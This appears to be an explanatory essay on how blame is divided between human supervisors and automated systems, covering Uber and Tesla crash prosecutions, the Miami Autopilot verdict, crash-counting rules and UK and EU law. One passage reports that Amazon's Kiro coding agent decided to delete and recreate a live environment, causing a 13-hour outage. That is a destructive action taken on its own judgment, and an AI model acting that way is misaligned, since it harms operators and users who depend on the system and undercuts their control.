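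The same thing happens in office work. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies about a two-member lending team that had done something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants. The story didn't show which member was at fault. Participants gave the human 7 to 14 more points of responsibility out of 100 when the other member was an AI than when it was a person, even when they had to imagine being that human. The researchers link this to a belief that AI has less autonomy. That belief and the effect may both weaken as agents make more decisions on their own.

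### Two prosecuted drivers

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down at a phone that was streaming a television show. In 2019, prosecutors decided they had no basis for charging Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

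The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but can't punish anyone, named Vasquez's distraction as the main cause and Uber's poor supervision of its drivers as a contributing one. It found that Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had also switched off the car's factory emergency braking during automated driving and cut the number of test drivers per car from two to one.

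The board also found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. Vasquez therefore had more control than Elish's definition allows, and some of the blame was fair. But she was the only person criminally charged, even though Uber had designed a job that required hours of watching and had done little to check that she was doing it.

Vasquez, unlike a Tesla owner, was paid to watch, which makes the legal case against her simpler. Her employer also had a duty to train and monitor her. Even professionals can find the division of responsibility unclear. The safety drivers interviewed for *Work with AI and Work for AI* (2023) described moral dilemmas in their work, and the study concludes that they bear risks created by the companies above them.

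Kevin Aziz Riad, an ordinary Tesla owner, was driving with Autopilot on in December 2019 when his car left a freeway near Los Angeles at 74 miles per hour, ran a red light and hit a Honda. The crash killed Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Prosecutors charged him with vehicular manslaughter, in what was probably the first US felony case against a driver using a widely sold driver-assistance system. He pleaded no contest and received two years' probation in 2023.

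Prosecutors regarded Aziz Riad as the driver of a car that had run a red light, and the charging documents did not mention Autopilot. A Tesla engineer testified that the car had detected a hand on the wheel but that nobody had pressed the brake in the last six minutes before the crash. Some drivers on the test track also kept their hands on the wheel and still failed to act. Because Aziz Riad did not go to trial, no jury considered how much Autopilot had contributed.

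### A fault the driver had already met

The NTSB blamed both the driver and the design for another 2018 crash. Walter Huang's Tesla Model X was on Autopilot in Mountain View, California, and a game was active on his phone. The car steered out of its lane and hit the damaged crash cushion of a concrete barrier at about 70 miles per hour, killing him.

The board found that Autopilot had steered the car towards the barrier because of the system's limitations. Huang had not responded, probably because the game distracted him and he relied on Autopilot too much. The board also found that Tesla's ineffective monitoring of drivers had made it easier for him not to pay attention.

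Huang had told his family that Autopilot had steered towards the same barrier on earlier trips, so he must have corrected it before. His family's lawyers could reasonably argue that the company had received a warning, while Tesla could reasonably reply that he knew from those trips that he had to watch the road there. The earlier takeovers would have been useful training data, but the investigation did not establish whether anyone at Tesla had examined them. Tesla settled with his family in 2024, just before the trial.

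### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known verdict concerns a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and struck a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

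McGee admitted to speeding, reaching for his phone and ignoring traffic signals, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group that supports Tesla in the appeal. He was also pressing the accelerator, which Tesla said overrode the car's control of its speed. He settled with the victims' side before the trial.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It decided the case under strict liability, which can make a company pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it was not careless. Compensation came to about $129 million. Tesla's share was $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026). The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had earlier turned down a $60 million settlement offer, according to Fortune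 (2025).

The jury's verdict agrees with the experiments in one respect, since it blamed the driver twice as much as the company. But the punitive damages made the case far more expensive for Tesla than its share of the fault would suggest. According to WSHB, a law firm that wrote about the verdict from the defence side, the trial judge had let the jury consider punitive damages because Tesla's marketing, together with evidence about design choices and warnings, could show that the company had knowingly disregarded a risk. The blame experiments leave out this kind of evidence, since their participants read a few sentences about a crash.

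The trial also showed that a driver who wants to prove the car was partly at fault may need a record that only the manufacturer can read. The judge sanctioned Tesla after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had said did not exist, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, listed the appeal as pending when it last updated its case page on July 9. The Chamber objects that the verdict would require carmakers to install features that are not standard in the industry.

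Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the "net" compensation. If "net" means Tesla's own share, the limit would be about $128 million. If it means the full $129 million in compensation, the $200 million in punitive damages would be within the limit. The Washington Legal Foundation wants no punitive damages, or no more than the amount of the compensation. Both limits would be lower if the jury put more of the blame on the driver.

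One verdict is weak evidence of how juries usually divide blame. Two California juries found in Tesla's favour in Autopilot cases in 2023, and most other cases end without a verdict. In September 2026, Tesla settled a suit over the death of Genesis Mendoza Martinez, whose car had hit a parked fire engine with Autopilot on, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The judge had already called the name "Autopilot" misleading. The terms are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the size of the settlement reflects Tesla's fault or its fear of another verdict like the one in Miami.

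### Who was driving in the last five seconds?

A driver who sees a crash coming usually grabs the wheel or brakes, which can switch off the driver-assistance system. The software may also switch itself off at the last moment. In 16 crashes with emergency vehicles and similar hazards, NHTSA found that Autopilot had given up control less than a second before impact on average. Counting only crashes in which the system was still running at impact would therefore attribute many such crashes to manual driving.

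Tesla counts a crash as involving its driver-assistance system if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, and NHTSA's reporting order uses a 30-second window. Both therefore include crashes in which the system switched off just before impact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system was on within 30 seconds of 100 crashes. It was still on at impact in 60, switched off during the last five seconds in 30, and switched off earlier in 10. Counting only the crashes in which the system was on at impact would give 60, Tesla's rule would give 90, and NHTSA's window would cover all 100.

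| Rule | Crashes with the system | Crashes counted as manual |
|---|---|---|
| On at impact | 60 | 40 |
| On in the last 5 seconds | 90 | 10 |
| On in the last 30 seconds | 100 | 0 |

The narrowest rule would bias a comparison with human drivers in the system's favor, both by leaving 40 crashes out of the system's record and by counting them against manual driving. The widest rule would count some crashes against the system that were probably the driver's own mistake, such as when she takes over calmly, drives for 25 seconds and then runs into somebody.

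These rules determine where a crash appears in the statistics, not who is legally at fault. In the Miami case, Tesla was not cleared even though McGee had his foot on the accelerator. But people who don't know when Autopilot went off can take "Autopilot was off" as a judgement about fault, and none of the blame experiments described here tested how much that phrase changes their judgement.

The log can also protect a company from a false accusation. The driver of the Tesla that hit a house in Texas said he was using Autopilot, and the victim's family sued both him and Tesla (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). The NTSB found that he "overrode" the system by pressing the accelerator, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Under a five-second rule, the crash could still count against Autopilot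 if it had been on just before.

### Amazon, Kiro and "user error"

Disputes over coding agents rarely reach a court, so there are fewer official findings. One of the best-documented disputes concerns Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers at Amazon's cloud business had let Kiro change a live system in December 2025. According to employees, the agent decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in, which led to a 13-hour interruption.

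Amazon publicly disputed this account. It blamed user error, saying an engineer's role had broader permissions than it should have. The company said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual command. It also said the interruption affected a single cost-tracking service in one region.

Both accounts can be true. The permissions made the deletion possible, and the agent decided to attempt it. A careful engineer with the same permissions would probably have looked for a less drastic fix. Calling the event user error because a person could have prevented it would excuse almost any mistake by a supervised agent.

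Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to blame the permissions, while employees who dislike having to use AI tools may have a reason to blame Kiro. Without the session log, outsiders can't determine how much warning the engineer had. Amazon later required a second person to review changes to live systems, which suggests it saw a weakness in its own safeguards as well as in one engineer's setup.

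The label may affect training too. If a company files such an incident under user error, its engineers have less reason to treat the deletion as an example of what the agent should avoid.

### How far the supervisor is responsible

The case for holding supervisors responsible starts with their choices. McGee bought the car, turned on Autopilot and reached for his phone, although Tesla had told him to pay attention. Participants in Beckers and colleagues' study mostly made arguments of this kind. They wrote that drivers had committed to supervising, should expect the system to fail and ought to know what the manual says.

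Responsibility may also make people more careful. In Skitka's experiments, people who expected to justify their performance missed fewer errors. The driver is also the only person who can brake in the seconds before a crash. A rule that excused every driver who trusted the software would reward drivers for being less attentive.

The opposing argument is that warning drivers to pay attention doesn't make them able to do so. Experiments on monitoring show that attention declines even in people who are trying, and a driver can't stop her mind from wandering just by deciding to. Beckers and colleagues argue that if using the automation reduces the driver's ability to respond, responsibility should shift towards the manufacturer. The manufacturer also knows more about the risk than the driver does. Most people expect to stay alert, but a company with millions of cars can measure how many drivers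 don't. It also decides how the car checks their attention and what it promises in advertisements.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because blaming the driver doesn't require clearing the company. Participants in the blame experiments could give both a high score. But when a court divides fault into percentages, every point it adds to the driver's share comes off somebody else's. This encourages each side to argue as if only one of them could have been seriously at fault.

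The driver's share of the blame should depend on what she could have done. It should be large if she chose to use her phone while a hazard was visible for ten seconds, and small if the car swerved without warning and left her one second to react. The company's share should depend on whether it could have foreseen such a lapse and reduced the danger at a reasonable cost. By these standards, the Miami jury's decision to hold both responsible was sensible, whether or not the $200 million award stands.

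The driver's consent has no bearing on what the company owes to bystanders such as Benavides Leon and Angulo, who had agreed to nothing.

### Three ways to write the rule

Tesla takes the simplest position, which is that responsibility remains with the human in assisted driving. The company maintained this after a driver died when neither he nor Autopilot detected a truck, according to PropertyCasualty360's *The road ahead for semi-autonomous vehicle crash liability* (2021). This position makes Tesla's expectations clear to owners, but it can't bind a court or an injured stranger, as the Florida verdict showed. It also leaves the driver equally responsible however good the software becomes.

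Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car can qualify as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it in order to intervene. While an authorised feature is driving, the person in the driving seat, called the "user-in-charge", can't be prosecuted for how the car drives. A company that has taken on responsibility for the feature is accountable to the regulator instead. If the car signals that the person must take over, she has a period of time to do so before she becomes responsible again.

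This design avoids asking people to watch for rare faults and then blaming them for missing one. The driver of a Level 2 car, however, remains fully responsible for driving offences. The design helps her only indirectly, by making it an offence to market a car in a way that could confuse people about whether it drives itself. The government plans to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

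Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, companies must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, overriding them and stopping them. The article specifically mentions automation bias. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training, authority and support. A firm that told an untrained employee to approve hundreds of automated decisions an hour would have trouble meeting this standard.

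These duties do not yet apply. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Cars fall mainly under separate vehicle rules, and ordinary coding assistants and chatbots are usually not high-risk. The Act therefore sets a good standard for oversight but does not cover most of the people whose corrections are described here.

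It also doesn't decide who compensates a victim. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does more to settle that, for products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product and can hold a manufacturer liable for defects that arise from updates under its control. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must also consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after release.

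### Retraining and blame

No experiment, verdict or investigation described here shows that retraining on users' corrections changes whom people blame. The stories in the blame experiments did not mention what the company does with takeovers. The criminal cases depended on what the driver did, and the Florida jury made no separate findings on how Tesla used its data.

The closest thing to evidence is an argument in the Washington Legal Foundation's brief that Tesla should be spared punitive damages partly because it uses safety data to keep improving Autopilot. On this view, a company that learns from its customers' corrections could deserve less punishment because it is trying to reduce the danger. This is an advocate's argument, and the appeals court has not yet ruled on it.

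Corrections could equally increase a company's responsibility. If 50 drivers have taken over at the same junction and the company has their clips, it can hardly claim that the fault was unforeseeable when another driver crashes there. A company that never looked at the clips might escape this argument, but that would not justify ignoring them. Researchers could test both possibilities cheaply by describing the same crash to three groups of participants. The first would be told only about the crash, the second that the company had recorded earlier takeovers at the junction, and the third that it had also retrained the software on them.
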